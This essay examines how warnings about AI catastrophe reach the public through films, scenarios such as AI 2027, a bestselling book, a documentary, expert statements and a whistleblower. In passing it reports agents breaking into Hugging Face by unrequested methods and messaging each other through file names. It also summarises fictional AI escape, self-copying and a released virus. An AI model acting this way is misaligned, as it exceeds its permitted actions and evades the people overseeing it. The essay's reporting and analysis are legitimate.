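The point about resources and shutdown needs its own example, and since July there has been a real one. In *Will AI Kill You?*, Singal calls the Hugging Face break-in a low-stakes case of what the paperclips illustrate, because the agents were single-minded about completing a task and broke the law along the way. He also reports a detail from an investigation by METR, an organisation that examines such incidents: one agent left another a message in a file name, telling it to go ahead if it accepted "permadeath". An agent that gives itself up for the task fits the paperclip example well, because survival matters there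 only when it helps to achieve the goal, whereas a Terminator fights for its own survival.

The break-in is a much poorer illustration of a worthless goal. The agents were trying to do well on a test that people had set them, but they used methods nobody had asked for.

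## Do stories and films persuade, and what do they cost in credibility?

A story can include the steps that the paperclip example leaves out, such as how a machine got its goal, who connected it to the outside world and why nobody switched it off. In 2025 and 2026, people worried about AI tried to supply those steps in an online scenario, a bestselling book and a documentary film. The effect of these works on their audiences is mostly guesswork, but researchers surveyed the audiences of two earlier disaster films, one about nuclear war and one about climate change. After watching the climate film, some viewers were more worried about the danger but less sure that it was coming.

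### Why people argue less with a story

Psychologists call absorption in a story "narrative transportation." An absorbed reader pictures the scenes, cares what happens to the characters and stops noticing the room, which leaves less attention for objections. Someone who would question the premise "AI will resist correction" in an argument is less likely to question it in a novel where an AI locks its engineers out, because the reader wants to know whether the engineers get back in.

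The psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock published the best-known experiments on how stories persuade in 2000. Students read a story in which a psychiatric patient kills a little girl in a shopping mall. Those who were more absorbed agreed more with views that fitted the story, such as that psychiatric patients should have less freedom, and marked fewer passages as ringing false. This may be partly because people who already feared psychiatric patients found the story more gripping. Telling students that the story was fiction made little difference, so a novel in which AI cures every disease could persuade readers of its premises as easily as one in which AI causes a catastrophe.

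On average, stories are barely more persuasive than figures. One meta-analysis of 50 studies with 13,113 participants found a correlation of 0.016 between the type of evidence and persuasion (95% confidence interval −0.014 to 0.045). If half of all participants changed their minds, a correlation that small would mean that 50.8% did in one group and 49.2% in the other. Stories did have an advantage in health messages that urged people to take preventive steps.

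The average may hide two opposite effects. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015), a meta-analysis of health messages, found that statistics did more to change beliefs and attitudes, while stories did more to change what people intended to do. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) found that stories raised people's sense of risk and their intention to act, and that video strengthened the effect on sense of risk. A story about AI might therefore do more to make people want a new law than to convince them of the reasons for it.

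These results don't apply neatly to AI risk. A health campaign can choose between one patient's story and the number of patients who died. There is no such count for AI catastrophes, so the alternative to a story is a chain of premises or a guess like Joseph Carlsmith's 5%. The choice may also matter less than writers suppose. Weber and Popova collected 206 effect sizes from meta-analyses of persuasion and found a median correlation of 0.11, or roughly 55% against 45% by the same conversion. Earlier meta-analyses of stories mostly covered people's views right after reading, which are a poor guide to what they will think by the next election.

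### A nuclear war film that helped the president

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, in which nuclear missiles strike the area around Lawrence, Kansas. An estimated 80 million to 100 million people watched. Campaigners for a nuclear weapons freeze organised viewing parties and hoped for a surge of support. Conservatives predicted hysteria, and some psychiatrists advised people not to watch alone. *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) describes how both sides misjudged the audience. The hotlines for distressed viewers stayed mostly quiet. A survey of parents the following night, reported in *Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear Holocaust Film* (1986), found that the film had not been very upsetting overall, although it upset older children more than younger ones.

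Researchers also telephoned random samples of Americans before and after the broadcast on the same evening. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) found no transformation in views of armaments or nuclear war. The one surprise was a "rally-round-the-flag" effect that helped President Reagan, whose arms policy the freeze campaigners wanted to stop. Overpeck cites a similar result in a *Time* magazine poll, where more people supported Reagan's nuclear policies after watching, and more thought nuclear war unlikely.

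Reactions to the film suggest how this could happen. Secretary of State George Shultz appeared on ABC as soon as the film ended, agreed that nuclear war was unacceptable, and said that was why the United States kept its weapons. Reagan made the same point two days later. Overpeck also describes a news programme's interviews with two politically active families. The Bartons, who supported a freeze, thought the film would shake people out of their complacency, while the Levys, who supported deterrence, thought it was propaganda. Neither family could name a specific part of the film that they agreed or disagreed with.

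The film showed what a nuclear war would do to Kansas, and few people disputed that. They disagreed about how to prevent one, which the film didn't address. A story in which AI kills everyone also leaves open how to prevent it. One frightened viewer may want a worldwide halt to AI development, while another may decide that his own country should build superintelligence before China does.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, asked about more than policy and found much larger effects. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, people rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war lower, had less wish to survive one and had less faith that their own political actions could help prevent it. Yet they were more likely to say they would take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had watched. Many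 of the changes also appeared among people who had not watched, so the weeks of public argument probably caused some of them. This makes it hard to say how much effect the film itself had, and it means that comparing viewers with non-viewers can miss much of a famous film's influence.

### More worried, less convinced

*The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), a film in which global warming shuts down an Atlantic ocean current and New York freezes within days, is a better test of the effects of inaccuracy. In *Double Impact*, Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz (2004) accepted that the current could shut down, but rated a new ice age as very improbable and the film's sudden temperature drops of 150 degrees Fahrenheit as false. They questioned 1,118 people at cinemas in six German cities, before and after the film. Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006) did the same with 301 people in Norwich, England, in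 *Does tomorrow ever come?*. In the United States, Leiserowitz used national surveys to compare people who had seen the film with people who hadn't, in his paper *The Day After Tomorrow*.

| Study | Sign that the film worked | Sign that it backfired |
|---|---|---|
| Leiserowitz, United States | 83% of viewers were concerned about global warming, against 72% of non-viewers | Viewers were more likely to think that warming could bring a new ice age |
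| Lowe and colleagues, Norwich | Average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 out of 5 | The rated likelihood of experiencing it in one's own lifetime fell from 5.55 to 5.32 out of 8 |
| Reusswig and colleagues, Germany | 82% took the main message to be that people should protect the climate | The share calling climate change "very probable" fell from 41.8% to 25.7% |

Leiserowitz thinks the American results prove that a film can have social impact "at scale". His viewers had chosen to buy a ticket, so some were probably more concerned to begin with, although he adjusted for demographic and political differences. They made up only about 10% of the population, so even if the film caused the whole gap of 11 percentage points, it would have raised national concern by about one point.

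The rise in Norwich was also small, at roughly a fifth of the typical spread in people's answers. About 61% of viewers gave the same answer before and after the film, 26% became more concerned and 12% became less concerned. Viewers also became more worried about radioactive waste and the loss of species, which have little to do with the film's story of New York freezing over. The film seems to have made some people generally uneasy about what humans do to the planet.

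The fall in perceived probability is the more interesting result for anyone planning a story about AI. Most of the Germans who gave up "very probable" moved to "rather probable", and the share calling climate change improbable rose only from 9% to about 11%. About 80% of the Germans thought the film exaggerated a sound scientific core, so the fall probably wasn't due to viewers dismissing the subject as Hollywood nonsense. Reusswig and colleagues suspect that people had expected slow warming, mostly in distant countries. The film showed them a sudden ice age in rich countries, which may have made climate change seem less likely. The researchers admit that this is speculative, and they had no control group, so they can't rule out that answering the question twice changed some answers.

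One viewer in the Norwich interviews complained that "you didn't know exactly where the truth ended and Hollywood started", and thought the film would have had more impact if he had known how scientific it was. Others said they would have taken the same material more seriously from the BBC. The film was easy to follow, and 83% of the Norwich sample could say that fresh water flowing into the Atlantic had caused the disaster, but it lost credibility because viewers couldn't separate the evidence from the special effects.

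Differences in viewers' prior beliefs and in the survey questions may explain why American viewers seemed more convinced while Germans and Britons became less so. Over 90% of the Germans already thought climate change probable before seeing the film, so their belief had more room to fall than to rise. Leiserowitz asked whether warming would bring more intense weather over the next 50 years, while the Norwich question was about the viewer's own lifetime. People may accept that a danger is real and still feel that the version on screen won't affect them.

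False details can also spread along with the concern. Inkstain's *Hollywood and Climate Change* (2004) describes a small survey by Andrew Balmford and a Cambridge colleague. People who had seen the film wanted to spend more of an imaginary $1,000 on reducing greenhouse gases, but were less likely to understand the science. When German viewers gave examples of what they had learned, however, 19% named the role of ocean currents, a real scientific subject that few of them would have seen in the news.

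A month after the film, the motivation seems to have faded in Norwich while the extra doubt mostly persisted in Germany, though both groups were tiny. Lowe and colleagues held discussion groups with 11 of their Norwich viewers a month later. One said he recycled more, but most of the urgency had gone, and several people said they had wanted to do something but hadn't known what. Reusswig and colleagues telephoned about 100 of their German viewers after four weeks. Before the film, 48 of them had thought climate change very probable. Straight afterwards 30 did, and a month later 33 did.

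Public attention was also brief. Leiserowitz and Philip Hart tracked visits to websites about global warming and found that interest was heightened from 10 days before the film's release until 19 days after it. Some organisations didn't put up their special pages until release day and missed the first week of this interest.

### A scenario with dates in it

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the most detailed of the recent AI stories. Daniel Kokotajlo led the work, and Scott Alexander helped turn it into prose. The scenario follows an invented company, OpenBrain, month by month as its AI systems take over more and more of its research. In the autumn of 2027, the staff find signs that their newest system is misaligned, and the reader chooses between two endings. In one, the company races on to stay ahead of China, and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the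 other, the company slows down and builds a system that people can oversee, and humanity survives, although a small committee ends up with an alarming amount of power.

Viewers of *The Day After* came away feeling less able to prevent a war. *AI 2027* addresses this weakness with two endings, which show readers a decision that would have saved everyone. But both endings assume that AI will improve very quickly, so neither is believable to a reader who doubts that.

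JD Vance, the American vice-president, said in May 2025 that he had read the story, and a YouTube version from the careers charity 80,000 Hours drew millions of views. Few of those people are likely to have read the technical forecasts published alongside it, which covered computing power, security, the goals of AI systems and the speed of progress. The forecasts probably still made the story more credible, because their existence suggested that someone had done the calculations.

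In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, the blogger titotal (2025) then checked some of the calculations and objected mainly to a forecast based on time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. With ordinary exponential growth, the horizon doubles at regular intervals. The *AI 2027* forecast gave a lot of weight to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

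Suppose the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The doublings then take 5, 4.5, 4.05 months and so on, and an infinite number of them would take only 5 ÷ 0.1 = 50 months. A target ten doublings away takes about 33 months to reach. A system that starts out a thousand times weaker needs about twenty doublings, but it gets there in 44 months. (With regular five-month doublings, the figures would be 50 and 100.) So the forecast depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve and hardly at all on how good AI is today. Growth may really speed up, particularly if AI systems help to build their successors, but the case for that has to come from evidence or argument, because the speed-up is built into the model as an assumption.

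The exchange that followed was unusually civil. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, looked over the critique before titotal published it, and had already released an updated model that dealt with some of the problems, though titotal thought most of the objections still applied. According to titotal, Lifland accepted some of them and promised changes to the write-up, but disagreed about method and philosophy. The authors' side also argued that publishing even a flawed model was worthwhile because people like titotal could see where the dates came from and attack them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, welcomed the substance of the critique but thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a fit with past data, and he disliked the word "bad" in the critique's title.

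*The practical value of flawed models* quotes a blogger who had experimented with the forecast's code. He admitted that he had been suspicious enough of the superexponential curve to set its probability to about zero, but had missed several other problems that titotal found. If someone who runs the code can miss them, an ordinary reader is unlikely to spot them, and for that reader the forecasts work rather like the meaningless equation in Kimmo Eriksson's experiment. One participant in the forum discussion wondered whether the scenario would have been better with no supplements at all. Leaving them out would have been more modest, but it would have given critics nothing to check.

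The title "AI 2027" also caused trouble. Kokotajlo's own median estimate at publication was 2028, and most of his co-authors' estimates were later still. In November 2025 he wrote that progress was running somewhat slower than in the story, and that he now said "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty. Forecasters are supposed to revise their estimates like this, but to somebody who remembers only the title, the revision looks like a doomsday prediction being postponed.

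At the end of 2026, the story's record is mixed. In its January 2027 chapter, the company's safety staff conclude that their system could probably hack into other servers and copy itself there if it ever got out. OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face six months before that date, although nothing suggests that they could have survived on their own for long. In the story's October 2027, a whistleblower's leaked memo turns the public against the company. Jacob Coxon's thread had a similar effect 13 months earlier, although he hadn't leaked anything. Matches like these are easy to find in a long story after the fact. The story's central claim, that AI will take over AI research during 2027 and reach superintelligence by about the end of that year, can't be judged yet.

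Including dates in a story can therefore raise or lower its authors' credibility. Heidy Khlaaf complained in September that the warnings about AI were unfalsifiable, but that complaint would be unfair to a story with dates, because readers can check it. If 2027 passes without the events AI 2027 describes, sceptics will quote its title for years. If those events do happen, the story will have earned its authors more trust than any number of statements that AI "could" kill us all.

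### Sable and the prime-numbered nests

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put an undated story in the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, after the argument. A company called Galvanic runs its new AI, Sable, overnight on famous mathematical problems, and Sable uses some of the time to plan its escape from the company's control. It copies itself elsewhere, gets money and finds people to work for it, many of whom don't know that Sable is their employer. Later it releases a virus that causes cancer. The survivors need AI to develop treatments, so they build more and more computers for it, until it no longer needs people.

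This story answers "how, exactly?" better than most of the answers newspapers printed in September 2026, because it explains where the AI gets its money, helpers and laboratory. But it also gives readers many more details that they may find implausible. According to the book's website, some people find the danger much more real once they vividly imagine one path to it. The story is meant to show that Sable always has other options and that the plot follows one of them arbitrarily.

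Putting the argument and the story in separate parts should help with the complaint from Norwich, because readers can tell where one stops and the other starts. But this only works for people who read both parts, and someone who hears about the book from a friend will probably hear about the cancer virus in the story.

The argument also includes short parables. In one, birdlike aliens feel strongly that a nest should hold a prime number of stones, and can hardly believe that other intelligent beings might not care. This makes the same point about goals as the paperclips, and nobody could mistake it for a forecast. It also lets the reader see human values from outside, which is harder to do with a story about a factory. But a parable can only illustrate the claim that a trained AI would end up with goals as foreign as the birds', not show that it's true, and Matthew Barnett and his colleagues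 at Mechanize dispute that claim.

The book reached the *New York Times* bestseller list, but reviews were divided. Before publication, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in a blog post also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that Yudkowsky and Soares had seen further ahead than he had, and told his readers to start by reading the book. The reviewer for *Reason* was not persuaded. Alexander's *Book Review*, on Astral Codex Ten, describes the middle part as a "specific sci-fi story", though one with appropriate caveats. Alexander takes the risk seriously and had just helped to write a similar story, so if he calls this one "sci-fi", hostile readers will too.

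Another blogger, who thinks the book's conclusion is far too strong, joked about writing a rebuttal with a 24-word title, arguing that there are low odds that anyone dies but the world probably faces serious challenges that merit cooperation. He guessed that editors would like it less. Publishers and audiences prefer eventful stories, and "AI causes some manageable trouble" is hard to turn into a plot. People who hold that view, or who think the chance of disaster is about 5%, will therefore tend to be missing from the bestseller lists however good their arguments are, and the public will hear a narrower range of views.

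### A documentary with a worried father

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, which opened in American cinemas in March 2026, tells a true story. Its co-director, Daniel Roher, was about to become a father and wanted to know what sort of world his child would live in. He appears in the film as what he calls a "pea-brain regular person" and asks simple questions of people who know more than he does.

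A narrator like this helps the audience understand the experts. When one of them uses an unfamiliar word, Roher can interrupt to ask what it means, which spares viewers from feeling stupid. He also gives the film a plot without inventing events. The audience can become absorbed in whether he will be less frightened by the end, while the claims about AI come from real people who are accountable for them.

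The film interviews more than 40 people, and they disagree. According to an Associated Press article carried by WTOP, the producer Ted Tremper first sent over 80 emails to industry leaders and got six replies. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind eventually sat for interviews, and the transcripts ran to about 3,300 pages. Viewers hear about AI systems that blackmail their programmers and about mass unemployment, but also about medical advances and a possible utopia. Roher coined the word "apocaloptimist" for his conclusion that both the harms and the benefits could come true and that people can still steer between them.

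Giving the optimists a fair hearing should help the film's credibility, since Ortwin Renn and Debra Levine list fairness to other views as a component of trust. It may also confuse viewers. Someone who hears one expert predict paradise and another predict extermination can easily conclude that nobody knows anything, especially if the film doesn't show which of their claims could be checked.

Roher and his co-director, Charlie Tyrell, deliberately avoided digital effects and used drawings from Roher's notebook and stop-motion animation. Viewers won't mistake a cardboard model for a realistic picture of the future. In *The Day After Tomorrow*, the effects were so realistic that viewers couldn't tell which parts had science behind them. But a drawing probably frightens people less than a tidal wave in Manhattan does, which some supporters of Roher's film may regret.

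In one of the most alarming moments, Roher asks whether this is a terrible time to have a child. Tristan Harris, who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, answers that he knows people working on AI risk who don't expect their children to reach high school. Liron Shapira included the exchange in his online show *Doom Debates*, for which he interviewed Harris and Tremper. The exchange is hard to forget, but it has no picture and, like Coxon's best-known sentence, doesn't explain what would happen.

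Harris also helped start the film he is interviewed in. He told Shapira that people inside AI companies had asked him to help raise the alarm after ChatGPT appeared, and that he then talked to his film-maker friends about making a film. He puts the chance that we are heading for a bad future at more than 50%. He has no financial stake in the film, and none of this is improper. Still, a viewer who took the film for a neutral survey might feel misled on learning how it started, so if the film doesn't explain this on screen, it would have been wise to do so.

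Tremper cites his 78-year-old father, who has never owned a laptop, as evidence that a beginner can follow the film. His father leaned forward, said "Wow" and, according to Tremper, fully understood it. A fairer test would be to ask him a week later to explain how AI might escape human control, preferably without his son present.

Shapira raised a different worry with his guests, that many people hear a discussion like theirs, agree that it's a crazy world, say they have a lot to think about and go home, and the concern "kind of dissipates". The Norwich viewers said something similar about themselves. The film-makers did at least prepare for this with a campaign website, which viewers of *The Day After Tomorrow* had lacked, and they encouraged people to watch in groups and talk afterwards. Harris also told Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026) in October that the race between companies and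 countries will change once people fear losing together more than they fear losing to each other. This partly answers the viewer who wants to beat China, but it depends on the agreement that the film was trying to bring about.

In that interview, Roher said he was "really scared". The hacks and other incidents since the film's release had alarmed many people too. In September, more than five months after this film for beginners opened, a large audience was suddenly asking how AI could kill everyone. This suggests that few of them had seen the film or that they remembered little of it.

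## Who is believed, and how bluntly should they speak?

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence warning that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Statement on AI Risk gave no scenario, probability or date. It relied for credibility on its signatories, hundreds of scientists and industry figures including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

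Ponca City News' *Experts say AI poses ‘extinction’ level of risk* called the warning "another boost" for American lawmakers and regulators who were already preparing to deal with AI. By then, Senator Chuck Schumer and his staff had met more than 100 chief executives, scientists and other experts, so it is hard to say how much effect the warning had on its own.

It did give later campaigners something to cite. Two years later, a policy adviser at ControlAI, a group that wants a ban on superintelligence, was still showing the list of names to British parliamentarians. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes two ways to open a meeting with nearly the same claim. If she says "AI poses an extinction risk", the listener asks "How so?", and she doesn't have the standing to make the case convincingly on her own. If she says that Nobel laureates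 and the heads of AI companies have warned of extinction, and hands over the list, the claim no longer comes from a stranger. The listener reads down the names and sometimes remarks, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates."

People listened to her because of the signatures, but she still had to explain the danger. The statement is the best-known sentence on the subject, but it leaves out how AI could cause extinction, how likely that is and what governments should do. It therefore didn't help when the public asked in September 2026 how AI could kill everyone. Leaving this out probably made the statement easier to sign. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and wants more safety research could sign alongside someone who puts it at 90% and wants a worldwide halt.

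A speaker's job can also change how people hear a number. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compared the warnings from inside AI companies to Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The same figure from another passenger would alarm few people. But unlike aircraft engineers, AI developers say that they don't understand much of what goes on inside their systems. García Martínez quotes Dario Amodei's guess that they understand perhaps 3% of it. In the experiments on expert testimony in *You Understand, So I Understand*, people found a forensic evaluator more credible when the evaluator claimed to understand the science and be able to explain it. Amodei's admission might therefore reduce people's trust in him, or his candour might increase it, and the experiments don't show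 which would happen.

### Are the warnings marketing?

The company heads who signed the 2023 statement gave it much of its force, but they are also the signatories sceptics trust least. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both seemed about to sell shares to the public. AFP reported in Prothom Alo that some sceptics said scary warnings make AI look powerful and worth a large investment. In *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, Ough (2026) describes critics who also suspect a plan to bring in regulation so expensive that new competitors could never challenge today's leaders. Others think talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already causing, such as job losses and discrimination.

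In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) calls these theories clearly false. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company ties, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. He also found a record of Amodei discussing the danger with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He adds that Yann LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, isn't worried, so owning such a company doesn't reliably lead people to warn about the danger.

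Some people who warn about AI have risked or given up money to do so. Alexander notes that Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024 without signing a promise not to criticise the company. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before his shares vested (became his to keep). Alexander considers this a sacrifice, probably of millions of dollars. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) takes the same fact to mean that he had no financial stake in Anthropic. Alexander has the better argument, because people who leave just before their shares vest lose them. However, Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI.

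Calling for a slowdown is weaker evidence of sincerity than resigning. Noah Smith argues on Noahpinion that a coordinated slowdown would hurt the leading companies by letting upstarts catch up, so their chiefs must really be afraid. His argument holds only if the upstarts are free to carry on. Amodei's proposal includes checks that all companies comply, and the leaders might keep their lead under rules that bound everyone. Companies also lose nothing by calling for a slowdown until one happens. Their actions are better evidence, but they are mixed. OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks in August. Earlier in the year, Anthropic dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, arguing that less cautious rivals would dominate if it stopped. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* asked whether an Anthropic employee who had talked about burning his shares would still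 do it once the company's stock market listing brought in billions.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay for Prospect magazine, the British science writer Philip Ball argues that the industry has imposed the extinction story on everybody else. He says Silicon Valley has spent years promoting a myth of super-smart men who build things the rest of us cannot comprehend, and that the possibility of their work ending the world only makes them seem more important. In his account, they also treat technical progress as a law of nature, so hardly anyone asks whether they have to build the thing at all. Ball suspects that they have come to believe the myth themselves. If so, the sacrifices described above don't answer his criticism, because they only show that people are sincere.

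Ball has a point about deference, and Josh Marshall made much the same complaint about insiders who predict catastrophes outside their own fields. Ball's claim about where the story came from is weaker. Two of the earlier figures he lists, Nick Bostrom and Stephen Hawking, weren't selling AI, and Alan Turing raised the worry before there was an AI industry.

A sincere warning can still be wrong, because people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. Evidence that a speaker isn't just marketing his company can also make him less useful as a witness. We listen to insiders because they may have seen something we haven't. If Amodei was already worried in 2013, he didn't invent the danger to sell shares in a company founded years later, but his worry also didn't come from what he saw inside that company. Listeners have to judge his reasons to tell whether he is right.

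### Was Coxon a plant?

Within a day of Coxon's resignation, people on the American right claimed that someone had put him up to it. Parker Thayer, a researcher at the conservative Capital Research Center, saw the start of a "VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats regulate AI. His evidence was that well-known campaigners on AI risk had shared the thread within minutes. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) added that Coxon had received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from a foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who funds much AI safety work and has invested in Anthropic. Elon Musk wrote of a "psy op (for lack of a better term)".

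None of this shows that anybody told Coxon what to say. Campaigners who fear AI would want to share such a thread whoever wrote it, and Townhall itself concedes that the connections don't necessarily disprove his claims. The Washington Post, in a passage quoted on the blog Althouse, said there was "little evidence" for the accusations. The supposed motive is also odd, because Bernie Sanders responded to the alarm with a plan to ban superintelligence and give 20-year prison sentences to people who work on it, and an investor in Anthropic would have little reason to pay for that.

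There is better evidence that he had help with publicity. On 24 September the news site Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, had been working with Coxon. It had an email of 9 September in which the firm tried to book him for an interview, and two people confirmed the arrangement. On the same day Bret Baier of Fox News had asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on his "whistleblowing and coming out", and he had answered, "Not at all." He made a narrower claim to the Washington Post, that he had not worked with any organisation to promote the thread before posting it. The email doesn't contradict that, because the firm sent it the day after he posted the thread. But if Pirate Wires is right, his answer to Baier was at best incomplete. Neither he nor the firm replied to the site's questions.

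Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* points out that the investigation doesn't show that Coxon made up his warnings. Many people get professional help with announcements, and if Coxon had told Baier that he had too, the story would have been small. His denial did more harm than the help, particularly because he was accusing companies of hiding what they think.

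In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, veteran AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) accepts that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt" but objects to how Coxon's story was told. He says the public heard about a programmer who took a fresh look at his work and was horrified, when Coxon had belonged to a movement worried about AI before he joined either company. That wouldn't make Coxon wrong, and it fits badly with the idea that Anthropic invented his views. But it does mean that his career is poor evidence that working at these companies convinces people that AI is dangerous.

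By then the warning had become associated with one party. Most of the members of Congress who called for action in the first days were Democrats, according to Ough. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 tweets from critics and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine became much more common straight after the resignation. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the AI industry, its political groups or the White House, which shared a post calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism". (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and some of its donors fund work on AI risk.) Johnston also found critics with no known industry ties and a few on the left. Like Thayer, he inferred a campaign partly from who posted what and when, but in both cases like-minded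 people might have reacted to the same news without coordinating.

The parties are far from completely divided. Members of both discussed their fears at a congressional round table in April, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office. Josh Hawley, a Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face break-in and called its conduct "reckless", as IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports. Still, once voters connect a warning with one party, some will judge it by that alone. Ann Althouse, a law professor and blogger, said it reminded her of climate change.

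### Saying "extinction" to legislators

Coxon also accused the industry of choosing its words too carefully. He wrote that leaders sound measured in front of the press, while many developers admit in private that they are afraid (reported in Romanian in Mediafax's *Ne-ar putea elimina pe toți până la sfârșitul deceniului*). After he posted, one Anthropic employee wrote in an internal chat that "Jacob took the group chat public", according to Business Today's *AI doomsday fears return*. Coxon's accusation is only partly fair to the chief executives, since three of them had signed a statement that used the word "extinction" in 2023. But when many of their employees agreed with Coxon at once, Zeteo asked what had taken them so long. Speakers who use mild wording may stay respectable for years and later appear to have been hiding what they thought.

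Nate Soares of MIRI had argued for blunt speech the year before in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He says that listeners pick up on embarrassment, so a person who seems ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone teaches them to find the belief shameful. He also thinks that mild proposals sound suspicious from people with extreme fears, as when someone who expects everyone to die asks for an annual report. He uses "courage" to mean saying what you believe, and he accepts that an arrogant tone can cause a backlash.

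Soares gives two kinds of evidence. At a dinner with an elected official, the boldest thing the other guests dared to say was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries, including superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. Soares also counted endorsements for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of about seven national security professionals he and Yudkowsky approached, five praised the book strongly, one gave qualified support and one had no time. But most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and an endorsement may mean only that the endorser thinks the book deserves discussion.

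García Martínez and her colleagues at ControlAI briefed more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025, and one in three publicly backed a campaign that acknowledges an extinction risk. People had told the group that no lawmaker would sign anything so strongly worded. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* reports that the campaign had the support of more than 125 British lawmakers by 2026, and partly credits thousands of messages from constituents. These results show that the word "extinction" doesn't put every politician off, but not that it works better than milder language, because nobody gave a similar group of parliamentarians a milder briefing. García Martínez also relied on the authority of Hinton and Bengio at every meeting, which may have contributed as much to her success as her bluntness did.

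The moderate side has even less data. Its main example is SB 1047, a California bill that, in Soares's words, "more-or-less" required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature weakened and passed it, and the governor vetoed it. A friend of Soares who helped write the bill concluded that it was slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that it was too timid, because politicians such as JD Vance saw AI regulation as a scheme to protect big companies. He admits that the veto fits both views. In the LessWrong discussion of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, a critic asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting a tougher one, since the companies and investors who lobbied against it surely wouldn't have. Soares answered that he had wanted a different bill that was openly about extinction, and that he remembered expecting it to be less likely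 to pass but better for the public debate.

The same critic offered another explanation for the warmer reception in Washington, that politicians listen now because AI has improved. This is a serious problem for both Soares's evidence and ControlAI's. If opinion was shifting anyway, speakers in 2025 would have done better than speakers in 2023 however bluntly they spoke. Soares's friend expressed a similar reservation.

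Other commenters doubted that one style could suit everybody. Someone who puts the risk at 25% but believes a badly designed halt would make things worse cannot honestly tell a senator that AI development should simply stop. One commenter advised such people to find a position they do hold with confidence, such as that the danger is real and society is doing too little about it, and to state it without apology. Another warned against treating a belief as obvious when the audience doesn't find it so. Speakers can also be blunt while stating the limits of their claims. In a written statement to US senators, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, called human extinction the most likely outcome of building smarter-than-human AI before anyone knows how to align it. In the next sentence, he said that present-day systems pose no existential threat.

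### Crying wolf

If a blunt warning says AI could kill everyone by 2030 and that doesn't happen, people may stop listening, as the villagers did to the boy who cried wolf. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested this worry with winter weather. Over a series of trials, participants decided whether to salt a town's roads, given a forecast of the overnight low and advice from a decision aid. If they didn't salt and the temperature fell below freezing, they paid a large penalty. The researchers varied how often the advice to salt proved unnecessary.

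Very high rates of false alarms led to worse decisions, but lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Stating a probability helped more, making people more likely to trust a warning and act on it, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). This makes sense, because a warm night seems to refute "the roads will freeze" but not "there is a 30% chance that the roads will freeze".

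The most important difference between the experiment and catastrophic AI risk is that the participants made the same decision repeatedly and soon learned how reliable the advice was. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of ice on each of 100 nights, anyone can check whether about ten of them were icy. Nobody can check forecasts of extinction this way, and even correct warnings could look like false alarms. If the risk were 10% in each of three successive decades, and someone correctly said so at the start of each one, humanity would still have about a 73% chance of surviving all three.

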